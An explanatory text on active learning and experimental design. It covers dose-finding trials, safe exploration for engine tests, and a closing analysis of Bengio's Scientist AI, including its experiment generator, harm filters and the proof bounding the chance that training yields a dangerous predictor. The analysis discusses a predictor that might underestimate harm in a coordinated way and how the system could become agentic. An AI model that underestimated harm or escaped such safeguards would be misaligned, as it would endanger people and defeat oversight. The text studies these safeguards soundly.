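In the cases so far, a badly chosen query wasted a label. When the query is an intervention, such as giving a patient a dose or raising the pressure in a fuel line, it can also injure someone or wreck the equipment. The danger is often greatest at the end of the range, where learners that use information scores tend to query.

### Why stronger interventions give more information

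Watching a system can show that two variables are related, but often not which one affects the other. An intervention sets one variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Any change that follows in the other variables is an effect of the intervention. Researchers write $do(X=u)$ for setting $X$ to the value $u$.

In a linear causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. If $X$ affects $Y$ with weight $b$, then setting $X$ to $u$ gives $Y = bu$ plus noise, which is a straight line through the origin. A strong intervention is therefore informative for the same reason as a distant measurement.

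Suppose an experimenter wants to tell an effect of $b=0.5$ from no effect, and the noise variance is 1. If the effect is real, each trial at input $u$ adds $b^2u^2/2$ nats of evidence for it on average. Going from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes 6.9 nats, which is about 55 trials at $u=1$, 14 at $u=2$, or one at $u=10$.

The squares of the interventions must add up to about 55, however the experimenter divides them. So if harm grows with the square of the dose, many weak doses do as much harm in total as a few strong ones that give the same evidence. If harm grows faster than that, as with a poison that the body can clear in small amounts, the weak doses do less harm in total. In either case, a score that counts only the information from the next query ranks the strong dose higher.

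Xu and Zhang (2026), in *FOCUS*, prove a general result of this kind for linear models with bell-shaped noise. For any two candidate models and any variable that the learner sets, the average evidence from one trial is

$$c + \tfrac12 q u^2,$$

where $c$ and $q$ depend on the two models but not on $u$, and $q$ is never negative. Even $u=0$ can give some evidence, because cutting a variable off from its causes changes how the others vary. But the formula is an upward-opening parabola, so a value inside the permitted interval never beats a suitable mixture of the two ends. The best plan therefore needs only passive observation and the endpoints. With six variables, the learner has 13 actions to choose from instead of infinitely many.

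In the simulations, the interval ran from −2 to 2, and every intervention set a variable to one of those two values. FOCUS started slightly more slowly than the competing methods but soon estimated both the causal graph and the effect sizes more accurately. It often found the right graph well before its estimates of the effect sizes settled.

Xu and Zhang use clinical trials to motivate their work, since stopping a trial too early can exaggerate a benefit and continuing too long can expose more patients to an inferior treatment. But FOCUS has no measure of harm. If the variable were a dose, the trial would use only the lowest and highest doses in the interval, so whoever set the interval would be responsible for the patients' safety.

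### Choosing the value as well as the target

Most earlier methods for designing causal discovery experiments chose only which variable to set and used a fixed value, such as 0. In *Interventions, Where and How?*, Tigas, Annadani and colleagues (2022) chose both the variable and its value. They scored each pair by BALD, with causal models in place of parameter settings, so the score was high where plausible models disagreed about what the intervention would do. For each variable, they searched for the best value between $-k$ and $k$. They suggest adapting this interval to the application, for instance when dosages have to stay within limits.

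On simulated non-linear systems of 50 variables, choosing the value this way led to fewer mistaken causal conclusions than always using 0. Drawing values from those already seen in the data did worse than using 0. Tigas and colleagues suspect this is because the models were already fairly certain about what happens at common values. That explanation works only if 0 was less common than the sampled values. Their tests on simulated gene networks don't compare ways of choosing the value, because they used 0 throughout to imitate switching a gene off.

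Another approach is to fix the strength of the intervention. In *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (Zhang, Cammarata and colleagues, 2022), the learner looks for an intervention that moves a system to a desired average state, such as the pattern of gene activity of another cell type. An intervention is a list of pushes, one per variable. Making all the pushes larger trivially reduces uncertainty, so the researchers fixed their overall size and let the learner choose only the direction. They also gave more weight to directions close to the estimated solution, an idea related to the output weighting of Sapsis, a coauthor of the paper.

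Fixing the overall size of a push prevents the learner from choosing ever larger ones, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A push of 1 on a single gene has the same overall size as a push of 0.1 on each of 100 genes, yet a cell might survive one and not the other.

A narrower question changes which variables the learner sets. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (Zhang, Dong and Huan, 2025) applies much the same idea as EPIG to causal questions. In its six-variable example, the question was how setting the third variable to 10 would affect the fifth and sixth. A learner built to gain information about all the parameters mostly set the first and second variables, while one built to answer the question set the third and second. The first learner gained more information about the parameters but substantially less about the answer.

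But a narrower question doesn't necessarily make the interventions gentler. In the model $Y=bu$, the effect of any dose depends only on $b$, and a stronger intervention always gives more information about $b$. EPIG chose inputs short of the range limit when the intercept was unknown, but this model has no intercept to estimate.

### What an unconstrained trial would do to its patients

The first trials of a cancer drug usually aim to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the rate of serious side effects stays acceptable. Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011) note in *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies* that if the measured response is linear in the dose, the learner should alternate between the two ends of the dose range. Half of the patients would then get the highest dose in the range.

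Side effects are more often a yes-or-no outcome, which is usually modeled with logistic regression. The best doses for fitting this model are those that cause a serious side effect in about 18% and 82% of patients, and half of the patients would get the higher dose.

Capping the risk at 33% per patient moves the two best doses to those with risks of about 5% and 33%. The trial then needs almost twice as many patients for the same precision. But the number it harms still falls, from 50 in a trial of 100 patients to about 37 in a trial of 195. (The calculation assumes that the experimenter already knows where those doses are, which is what the trial has to find out.)

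A trial that aims only to find the best dose may not need extreme doses. Fedorov and colleagues assume that the response rises linearly with dose and that the best dose is the one that produces a chosen response. They compare a design that uses only the two ends of the dose range with one that gives each patient a dose close to the best one. For large trials, both designs locate the best dose equally well. With doses from −1 to 1, a best dose of 0, and a slope and noise variance of 1, the squared distances of 400 patients' doses from the best dose add up to 400 in the first design and about 6 in the second.

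Extreme doses help to estimate the slope, but once the doses are centred on the crossing point, the slope has little effect on where that point lies. The choice between learning and treating patients well therefore depends partly on what the trial is meant to estimate.

### Giving everyone the dose that looks best

The second design works that well only if someone limits the estimated slope in advance and gets its direction right. Fedorov and colleagues found that the untuned version, which gives each patient whatever dose currently looks best, can fail permanently.

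Suppose the first two readings happen to give a slope estimate close to zero. The line then seems to reach the desired response far outside the range, so the next patient gets the dose at the limit, and so does the one after that. Repeated readings at a single dose barely improve the estimate of the slope, so the rule may never move away from the limit.

Of 10,000 simulated trials that each began with two patients and had a straight-line response, 1.9% were stuck at an end of the range after 100 patients and 1.8% after 400. When the response was a curve and the aim was to find its peak, 11.3% were stuck after 100 patients and 10.9% after 400. Starting with more patients prevented the problem for the straight line, but some trials with the curve still got stuck.

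So learners that aren't driven by uncertainty can also give extreme doses. This rule is one of them, and some of its patients end up at the dose limit because it doesn't collect the information that would correct its mistake.

### A limit on the chance of an overdose

One remedy is to exclude doses that are probably too high. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) describes how Haines, Perevozskaya and Rosenberger built optimal designs for early cancer trials in 2003 and added a constraint to avoid highly toxic doses. The strict form of such a constraint allows a dose only if it is unlikely to exceed the maximum tolerated dose. A relaxed form replaces the maximum tolerated dose with one that has a different rate of side effects.

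For example, suppose the learner's belief about the tolerated dose is bell-shaped, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that the permitted chance of an overdose is 10%. The highest dose it may give is then 3.1. If later readings leave the mean at 5 but reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, the limit rises to 4.4. Uncertainty alone can therefore rule out a dose that the learner could give if it were more certain.

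Within the limit, the learner still uses the information score to choose doses, so it will often choose one exactly at the limit. In the logistic example, the higher of the two best doses had a risk of 33% because that was the limit. An error in the limit, or in the beliefs used to set it, therefore directly affects the doses patients receive. More recent work, such as *LORDs* (2025), still restricts optimal designs in trials that study side effects and benefits together.

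### A penalty on the dose

A penalty lets every dose compete but subtracts something for the harm it may do. The first reading of the straight line with unit priors and unit noise gives $\tfrac12\ln(2+x^2)$ nats. If doses run from 0 to 10 and harm grows with the square of the dose, the learner could maximise

$$\tfrac12\ln(2+x^2) - \lambda x^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much information one unit of harm is worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x=\sqrt{1/(2\lambda)-2}$, as long as the result is within the range.

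| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Best first dose | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 or more | 0 | 0.35 |

A penalty weight of 0.05 lowers the dose by more than 70% and halves the information. At 0.25 the learner gives no drug, and below about 0.005 the penalty is too weak to keep it from choosing a dose of 10. The right weight can't be derived mathematically, because someone has to decide how many nats of information would justify an injury.

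The shape of the penalty matters as much as its weight. If doses up to 2 are harmless and anything above 2.5 is lethal, the learner with a weight of 0.05 gives its first patient a lethal dose. A hard limit at 2 would prevent this.

A fixed penalty also matters more as the trial goes on. After the first reading at 2.8, a second one there would yield less information but do the same harm to the patient. The learner with a weight of 0.05 therefore gives a dose of zero to the second patient and to dozens after that, so it learns very little more about the drug's effect.

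Fedorov and colleagues avoid this with a penalty that shrinks along with the uncertainty. With a straight line and a noise variance of 1, the next dose is the one that maximises

$$s^2(x) - \frac{2\,\varphi(x)}{\sum_i \varphi(x_i)},$$

where $s^2(x)$ is the model variance, $\varphi(x)$ is the penalty for a dose $x$, and the sum runs over the doses given so far. As patients accumulate, both terms fall at about the same rate, so the balance between them stays roughly constant.

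The penalty for each patient is the squared distance from the best dose plus a fixed amount $c$. Under the best design, the average squared distance from the best dose equals $c$. With $c=0.1$, a typical dose is about 0.32 from the best one, whereas the unpenalised design always puts it 1 away. A higher $c$ leads to more extreme doses, because it is worth learning more from each patient when each one adds a large fixed penalty. Many arrangements of doses do equally well because, as in the first example, information about a slope and this kind of harm both grow with the square of the distance.

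The learner doesn't know the best dose, so the rule uses the learner's current estimate. None of the simulated trials with a continuous response got stuck at the limits, whether the response followed a line or a curve. For the curve, with three starting patients and 400 in all, the average total penalty was about a tenth of the penalty from giving everyone the dose that looked best.

When a trial measures both benefit and side effects, the penalty can depend on both. *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) tests one from the work of Dragalin, Fedorov and others:

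$$\varphi = p_E^{-C_E}\,(1-p_T)^{-C_T}.$$

Here $p_E$ is the probability that the dose works, $p_T$ is the probability that it is toxic, and the two constants set how much each matters. The design divides the information by the average penalty instead of subtracting the penalty from it. With both constants at 1, a dose that works for 50% of patients and harms 20% has a penalty of 2.5. A dose that works for 60% and harms 80% has a penalty of 8.3, so it has to be far more informative to be worth giving. The penalty grows without limit as toxicity approaches certainty, whereas a penalty on the squared dose stays bounded within a fixed dose range.

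In *Adaptive Model-Based Approach for Designing Dose-Finding Studies*, Dragalin, Fedorov and Wu conclude that adaptive model-based designs reasonably balance the interests of patients in the trial and future patients. They also note that a conventional optimal design is the most accurate only if the initial parameter guess is close to the truth. An adaptive trial can correct a bad guess, but its first patients still get doses based on it.

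### Engine tests with a required probability of safety

Engineers face the same problem when they test a new engine or fuel system. They want a model of how it responds to its controls, but some settings push the pressure or temperature past what the parts can stand. Often nobody knows exactly which settings those are, so the learner has to identify them while it collects the rest of its data.

Safe active learning deals with this by keeping two models. One predicts the output of interest, and the other predicts whether a setting is safe. Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a Gaussian process classifier for the second. The general procedure is as follows:

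1. Start with a few settings that an engineer knows to be safe, and measure there.
2. Fit both models to the readings.
3. For every candidate setting, calculate the probability that it is safe.
4. Discard the candidates whose probability is below the required level.
5. Query the remaining candidate with the highest predictive entropy, then go back to step 2.

If the only safety reading were whether the equipment broke, the learner could locate the boundary only by crossing it. A continuous reading is much better, because a pressure that keeps rising towards the limit gives a warning. Suppose, then, that the safety model predicts the margin, meaning the limit minus the pressure. If its prediction at $x$ is bell-shaped with mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, a requirement of 95% safety means

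$$m(x) - 1.64\,s(x) \ge 0.$$

Suppose the margin has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 2 everywhere, its kernel is proportional to $e^{-(x-x')^2}$, and a noiseless test at $x=0$ gives a margin of 3. The 95% requirement then permits settings up to 0.55 away from that test. The output is most uncertain at the edge of this region, so the learner queries there. If the new reading is favourable, the region grows and the learner next queries at its new edge.

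The learner still queries extreme inputs, but these now lie at the edge of the region the model classifies as safe. At that edge, the estimated probability of safety equals the minimum the engineer allowed. If the learner makes most of its queries there, tests will fail at close to the permitted rate, which is about five in 100 when the minimum is 95%.

If a single failure destroys the engine, the engineer needs a guarantee for the whole series. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so a 99.95% probability of safety on each of 100 tests keeps it at or below 5%. This stricter requirement raises the multiplier in the condition from 1.64 to 3.29 and shrinks the permitted step in the example from 0.55 to 0.31. Schreiter and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability of failure for their algorithm, which they tested on keeping an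 inverted pendulum upright.

### When the safety model is wrong

Any bound of this kind depends on the accuracy of the model that supplies the probabilities. If the pressure in the example varies twice as fast as the kernel implies, the correlation between the margins at 0 and 0.55 is 0.30 instead of 0.74. The learner then calculates a 95% probability that its next test is safe, when the correct probability is 68%.

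The choice of prior also affects safety. Far from any reading, a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean. If the prior for the safety margin has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, every setting starts with a 99.4% chance of being safe. A learner that requires 99% could then go straight to the far end of the range, where the output is also highly uncertain. With a prior mean of zero, the same settings start with a 50% chance of being safe and are off limits until nearby readings raise that chance enough.

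The materials network had a similar fault. Its error bars were far too short for fluorine compounds, which led to poor queries. In an engine test, this kind of mistake could break the engine. Checking the safety model only on settings close to the starting ones wouldn't reveal the problem, for the same reason that calibrating on familiar materials didn't.

### Safety along the way

A fuel system's pressure depends on recent settings as well as the current one. Two settings may each be safe when held steady, but a sudden change from one to the other can cause a dangerous surge. In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2018), the learner therefore plans a path through the settings in short sections, choosing each one based on the safety requirement and the readings so far.

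The safety of a whole section is harder to calculate than that of a single setting. If each of 100 moments is 99.9% safe, the section could be anywhere from 90% to 99.9% safe, depending on how much the risks overlap. The learner can estimate the section's safety by drawing many possible pressure curves from the model and counting how many cross the limit. But a risk of one in 10,000 shows up only once in every 10,000 curves on average, so a reliable estimate requires a great many curves for each section the learner considers.

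*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes* reduces this work with a provable bound based on the median of the highest value along a section. Half of the simulated curves fall on each side of the median, so a fairly small number of curves is enough to estimate it. The method explored as fast as before with far fewer simulated curves, and the researchers validated it on a real engine. However, it still relies on the same Gaussian process to predict the pressure correctly.

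### Expanding a known safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, instead aims to find the best-performing setting without ever testing one that performs below a threshold. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and assumes a limit on how steeply performance can change from one setting to the next.

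The steepness limit allows each new reading to extend the safe set. If performance at a tested setting is at least 3 units above the threshold and can change by at most 2 units per unit of the control, every setting within 1.5 units of the tested one is safe. Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers only settings that might enlarge the set or might be the best, and it queries the most uncertain of these.

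It guarantees that, with high probability, no test in the whole run is unsafe. This holds only if the steepness limit and the model's error bars are right. If performance can actually change by 5 units per unit of the control, only settings within 0.6 are certain to be safe, and a test at 1.5 could fail badly.

Under a steepness limit, an untested setting counts as unsafe until a chain of safe readings leads to it, even if the Gaussian process predicts a good result there. This prevents the jump described above, to the far end of the range. The disadvantage is that if the best settings lie beyond a band of unsafe ones, the learner will never reach them and will choose the best setting on its own side instead.

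Expanding the safe set can also waste tests. Turchetta and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that earlier methods guaranteed their results by learning about the safety of every possible decision, including those of no use for the task. They propose an add-on to an ordinary algorithm. The algorithm suggests a query without regard to safety, and the add-on tests nearby safe settings only when this is needed to determine whether the suggestion is safe. In their experiments, this did better than the existing methods.

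The choice of acquisition function affects safety as well as efficiency. A learner that scores settings by how much they would reveal about the whole range will keep suggesting ones at the edge of the safe set. If the engine will run only at moderate speeds, a score such as EPIG, with those speeds as its targets, makes the learner less likely to choose edge settings. The learner then requests fewer dangerous settings, so safety depends less often on the safety model being right.

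### Harms that nobody wrote down

The "robot scientist" that King and colleagues built in 2004 saved money by weighing what each experiment would reveal against the price of its materials, which was the only cost it included.

A chemistry robot with the same rule might have to choose between two equally informative experiments. One uses £2 of chemicals and gives off a toxic gas, and the other uses £5 of chemicals and is harmless. The robot would run the first, because the rule's cost term includes the price of the chemicals but not the harm from the gas.

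The original robot did not need a term for such harms because every experiment it could choose was a way of growing yeast. A person had already kept the laboratory safe by limiting the robot's options, just as the engineer in Chau and colleagues' example removed the damaging combinations before the design began. This protection weakens as the number of options grows, because nobody can inspect every combination that a system might compose for itself.

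Constraints also cover only what is measured. If a learner must keep a fuel pump below its pressure limit but no sensor measures temperature, it will treat a setting that overheats the pump as safe. It may even be more likely to query that setting, because few engineers will have run the pump that hot and the model will be uncertain about the result.

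## Experiments chosen by a Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-workers have proposed Scientist AI, a system that would form theories, estimate probabilities and suggest experiments without having goals of its own. Unlike the yeast robot, it could design experiments in any field of science. It would favour experiments with a high expected information gain, the same measure that leads a learner fitting a straight line to query the ends of its range. The designers add several safeguards, but the main ones rely on estimates of harm, which are likely to be least reliable for the unfamiliar experiments that score highly.

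### From theories to proposed experiments

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data. Each theory gets a higher probability the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. A neural network, called the inference machine, then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

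Research with this system would run in a cycle:

1. The system holds a distribution over competing theories.
2. An experiment generator proposes experiments, with a probability that rises with the information they should give about which theory is right.
3. People carry out the proposed experiments or simulate them.
4. The results join the data, the theories' probabilities change, and the cycle starts again.

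There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the generator would be a GFlowNet, a neural network that learns to produce varied samples and to produce high-scoring ones more often.

Calculating the exact gain during training would also be slow, so a second network learns to estimate it from simulations. The system draws a candidate experiment, then a relevant theory, and then an outcome as if that theory were true. The estimator's training target is the logarithm of

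$$\frac{p(\text{outcome}\,|\,\text{theory, experiment})}{p(\text{outcome}\,|\,\text{experiment})}.$$

BALD comes from this same ratio. In the first section's example of two equally likely predictions, 95% and 5%, the target is $\log_2(0.95/0.5)=0.93$ bits in 19 of 20 simulations and $\log_2(0.05/0.5)=-3.32$ bits in the twentieth. These targets average 0.71 bits, which is the BALD score, and a network that minimises its squared error will learn to output that average.

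This training requires no real experiments. But the simulated outcomes all come from the system's own theories, so they never include an outcome that every theory rules out. MacKay's warning about assuming that the set of hypotheses is right applies to the estimator too.

### Why its designers call it non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues want to show that AI can advance science without reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act in ways that earn rewards. They describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on three properties: affordances (the range of actions a system can take), goal-directedness and intelligence. They think a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear most. Because they want Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, they restrict its affordances and goal-directedness.

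A Scientist AI's only action is to output probabilities. It also lacks goal-directedness, in the sense that nothing in its training favours one state of the world over another. A chess program is goal-directed because it is built to win. A classifier is also goal-directed if it gives double weight to one class, but an ordinary classifier is not.

Several precautions are meant to keep the system this way. Training uses a fixed dataset and changes only the system's own parameters. The system starts afresh with every question, as in the "memoryless" design that Bengio describes in *Introducing LawZero*. Users can ask about an imaginary world in which the system's answer has no effect, so it can't gain accuracy by making its own predictions come true. A theory that encodes a hidden agenda would need extra instructions, and each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so ten extra bits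 reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

Bengio and colleagues add two more safeguards for experiments. Scientist AI itself would filter out dangerous or unethical proposals. To deal with proposals that would tamper with the source of the information, they suggest defining experiments so that tampering is out of scope and treating the AI's own computations as outside the imagined world.

### What LawZero has said since

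LawZero, the organisation Bengio launched to develop the idea, has since described experiments differently. In a March 2026 overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that informative experiments can do harm, but say their system neither runs experiments nor wants new knowledge. If two theories fit the data equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity and averages across both possibilities". They say it has no drive to settle the matter by intervening, and "no channel through which a user could instill one".

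The two accounts are compatible if the 2025 one describes a whole research system and the 2026 one describes only the predictor at its core. The predictor can be indifferent to new knowledge while a generator attached to it searches for informative experiments. But the remark about users seems too strong. Information gain depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, under each theory and overall. Anyone who can get those probabilities from the predictor can calculate the gain, rank the experiments and run the best one.

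A formal safety case followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that no training signal reward the predictor for what happens after it releases an answer, a property they call consequence-invariance. They prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

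$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar training loss before training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

They argue that both numbers are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training rewards it for doing so. Their example is a filter for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. (The theorem itself doesn't assume independence.)

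This argument gives little reassurance about extreme experiments, since a single underestimate of harm could cause an explosion. The safety case explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover the safety of agentic systems that people build around the predictor.

So far, these designs and arguments have had little testing. The one experimental study on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, which is unrelated to how a system picks experiments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. LawZero does not appear to have published a test of the experiment generator.

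### Sampling instead of maximising

Without such a test, the best evidence about the generator comes from simpler learners that use the same score. The argument below applies the earlier results to the proposal, and Bengio and colleagues do not make it themselves.

The generator samples experiments instead of always proposing the one with the highest score, so it proposes extreme experiments less often. For the first reading of the straight line, with unit priors and unit noise, the gain is $\tfrac12\ln(2+x^2)$ and the range runs from −10 to 10. A learner that maximises the gain always measures at an end. Uniform sampling places 50% of settings in the outer half of the range, beyond 5 in either direction. That share rises to about 67% if the probability of choosing a setting is proportional to its gain, and to about 72% if it is proportional to the exponential of the gain.

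Sampling also limits the damage from errors in the gain estimator. Suppose the estimator correctly assigns 99% of experiments a gain of 1 nat but mistakenly assigns the rest 10 nats. A learner that maximises estimated gain would choose only from the overestimated 1%, while one that samples in proportion to estimated gain would choose from them about 9% of the time.

Even so, a whole research programme is likely to include extreme experiments. When settings are sampled in proportion to the gain, about 15% of draws fall beyond 9 in either direction, so a series of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one. The chance is 88% under uniform sampling, so much of the danger comes from allowing such settings at all.

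Sampling can also be more dangerous than maximising, because it is affected by how many experiments of each kind there are. Suppose a system can compose 1,000 safe experiments worth 1 nat each and 9,000 hazardous ones worth 0.5 nats each. Maximising always picks a safe one, while sampling in proportion to the gain picks a hazardous one 82% of the time. This could easily happen in chemistry, where there may be far more ways to make a procedure dangerous than to keep it safe.

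### Filtering experiments by estimated harm

The proposed filter estimates how much an action would raise the probability of a harm its designers have specified, and blocks the action if the increase is too large. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. It also estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds it. The filter could check a proposed experiment in the same way, by estimating how much running it would raise the probability of harm.

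Such a filter should catch many dangerous experiments, including unusual ones. The toxicity of a dose far above any tested in a trial may still be well known, because doctors have treated people who took it by accident. The design in *Safety from Honesty* relies on this kind of transfer between settings, which it justifies by assuming that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones.

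The filter is weakest when the same gap in knowledge makes an experiment informative and its danger hard to predict. Suppose all the data on a chemical reaction come from temperatures below 200 °C, and two theories disagree about how much product it yields at 400 °C, so a test at that temperature has a high expected gain. But above 300 °C the mixture breaks down and gives off a toxic gas, which neither theory includes. Both theories predict a risk near zero, so the filter approves the test. The materials networks failed in the same way on fluorine compounds.

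The best reply is that a proper Bayesian system would consider other theories besides those two, including some in which the mixture breaks down. The probability it kept on these would raise its estimate of harm at temperatures nobody has tried, so the filter would become stricter as proposals moved further from the data. Avoiding confident mistakes about harm is a central aim of the project, and Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* lists them among the things we can't risk from a superintelligent AI.

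I think this reply is right about an ideal system, but it doesn't establish what a trained network will do. In the formal safety case, Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to well-established theories that fail when experiments test them under new conditions. They also measure the predictor against the ideal Bayesian answer given its data, and do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

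How rare errors are depends on the mix of queries the predictor receives, and an experiment generator changes that mix. Suppose that 1% of ordinary proposals are dangerous, and that the filter approves every safe proposal but also misses 5% of the dangerous ones. About one approved experiment in 2,000 is then dangerous. If the generator favours unfamiliar experiments, so that 10% of its proposals are dangerous and the filter misses 40% of those, the figure rises to about one in 23, even though the filter hasn't changed.

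Bengio and colleagues note that many individually acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, and they leave methods for budgeting the total risk to future work. Their filter measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of harm. If 100 experiments each raise the log-odds of the same accident by 0.05, and the increases add up, its probability rises from 0.01% to about 1.5%.

### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

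A stricter filter would listen to the theories that predict the most harm instead of averaging over all of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If all the members are equally credible, the highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be lower than the correct member's estimate. Since some theories are more credible than others, they pick the theory $\tau$ that maximises

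$$P(\tau\,|\,\text{data})\times P(\text{harm}\,|\,\tau,\text{experiment}),$$

and use its harm estimate as the bound. They prove that, with enough data, the true risk is no higher than this bound. The proof requires that the true theory start with a probability above zero and that the observations be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

This does help with unfamiliar experiments, but the result can be erratic before there is enough data. Suppose that under a simple theory, a drug's side effects grow in proportion to the dose. Under a rival theory that takes ten more bits to write down, the drug is also lethal above a certain dose. All the data come from low doses and fit both theories equally well, so the simple theory has a probability of 99.9% and the rival 0.1%. Someone now proposes a dose that would be lethal if the rival theory is right, and the filter blocks anything with a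 risk above 1%.

| Risk of death at the new dose under the simple theory | Average over both theories | Cautious bound | Decision using the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.15% | 100% | Block |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | Allow |

In the top row, the rival has the larger product, so the bound rightly blocks a dose that the average would allow. In the bottom row, the simple theory predicts ten times as much risk, which makes its product the larger one. The bound therefore falls from 100% to 0.5%, and the filter allows the dose. The theorem still holds, but it applies only once enough data have accumulated, and this learner has no data from high doses.

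Chosen experiments also break the assumption of independent draws, since each one depends on the earlier results. The same paper derives bounds without that assumption, and states that such bounds are generally looser when they hold with higher confidence. Ville's inequality, a standard result, illustrates this trade-off. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a fraction $\delta$ of its starting value is at most $\delta$, even if the learner chooses its experiments as it goes. So if the rival theory is true and started at 0.1%, we can be 95% confident that its probability never falls below 0.005%.

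A filter could therefore consider every theory above 0.005% and use the highest estimate of harm among them. But up to 20,000 theories could exceed that threshold at once, and for almost any new experiment at least one of them will probably predict disaster. Such a filter would be safe but might permit hardly any research. It would also miss any hazard that every candidate theory leaves out, as in the 400 °C test.

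### People who choose, and narrower questions

In the 2025 proposal, people carry out the experiments, so they can refuse any that look dangerous. How much this adds depends on whether they make different mistakes from the filter. If the people and the filter each miss 10% of dangerous experiments, together they miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. For hazards that nobody has written about, both may well make the same mistakes, because the system learned from the same literature as the chemists. Careful review also becomes difficult if a generator produces thousands of proposals.

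People can also modify a proposed experiment rather than just approve or refuse it. A chemist could raise the temperature in steps of 20 degrees, using a tiny sample and a gas detector, and would probably notice the breakdown at 300 °C before anyone got hurt. Safe active learning expands its permitted region in much the same way. A generator that scores one experiment at a time would rank going straight to 400 °C above these small steps, because it gives more information at once.

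Another option is to score experiments by their information about a stated question, as EPIG does, rather than about every theory. For the straight line, a learner that needs only the outcome at $x=1$ gets the most information from a first reading at $x=2$. But sampling weakens this protection against extreme inputs, because EPIG is still fairly high at the ends of the range. The table compares the two scores by the share of first readings that fall in the outer half of the range.

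| How the learner picks a setting | Gain about all parameters | EPIG for the outcome at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the score | 67% | 53% |
| In proportion to the tenth power of the score | 99% | 16% |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0% |

With proportional sampling, EPIG puts slightly more readings in the outer half than uniform sampling would. Making the sampling probability rise more steeply with the score helps if the score peaks in a safe place and does harm if it peaks at an extreme. The 2025 paper states that the probability should rise with the gain but doesn't specify how steeply.

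A narrower question can also lead to dangerous experiments. If someone asks what happens at 400 °C, the most informative experiment may well be at that temperature. The method protects people only from extremes that are irrelevant to the question.

### Does the score amount to a goal?

Bengio and colleagues define a goal-directed system as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. Information gain doesn't favour any particular result of an experiment. Swapping the names of two theories wouldn't change any experiment's score. The straight-line learner would measure at 10 whether that was a thermometer's position or a dose of poison. Its formula has no term for harm, so the learner neither seeks nor avoids it.

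When someone blocks a system that has a goal, it might look for another route or conceal what it is doing, whereas a generator without memory draws again from the same distribution. If the hospital bans doses above 2, the score doesn't reward the generator for getting the ban lifted.

The opposing argument can start from the same definition. The setting of an experiment is part of the world, and a score that ranks a dose of 10 above a dose of 0 ranks one state of a patient above another because of the predicted consequences. The rule in *Safety from Honesty* forbids any training signal that rewards a predictor for the predicted consequences of releasing its answers. The information people would get from an experiment is a predicted consequence of proposing it, so a generator that learns from information gain would break this rule if the rule covered generators.

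It covers only the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues defend a similar division in their own design, where a neutral estimator checks the output of a generator that need not be neutral. But for experiments, this division makes safety depend entirely on the estimates of harm, including those for conditions that nobody has tested.

Repeating the loop makes it look more like an agent. The 2025 paper warns that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query. The research cycle does something similar, but more slowly and with people in between. Although the predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions, every result is stored in the dataset that later proposals depend on. Over hundreds of rounds, the score would influence which compounds a laboratory makes and what equipment it buys.

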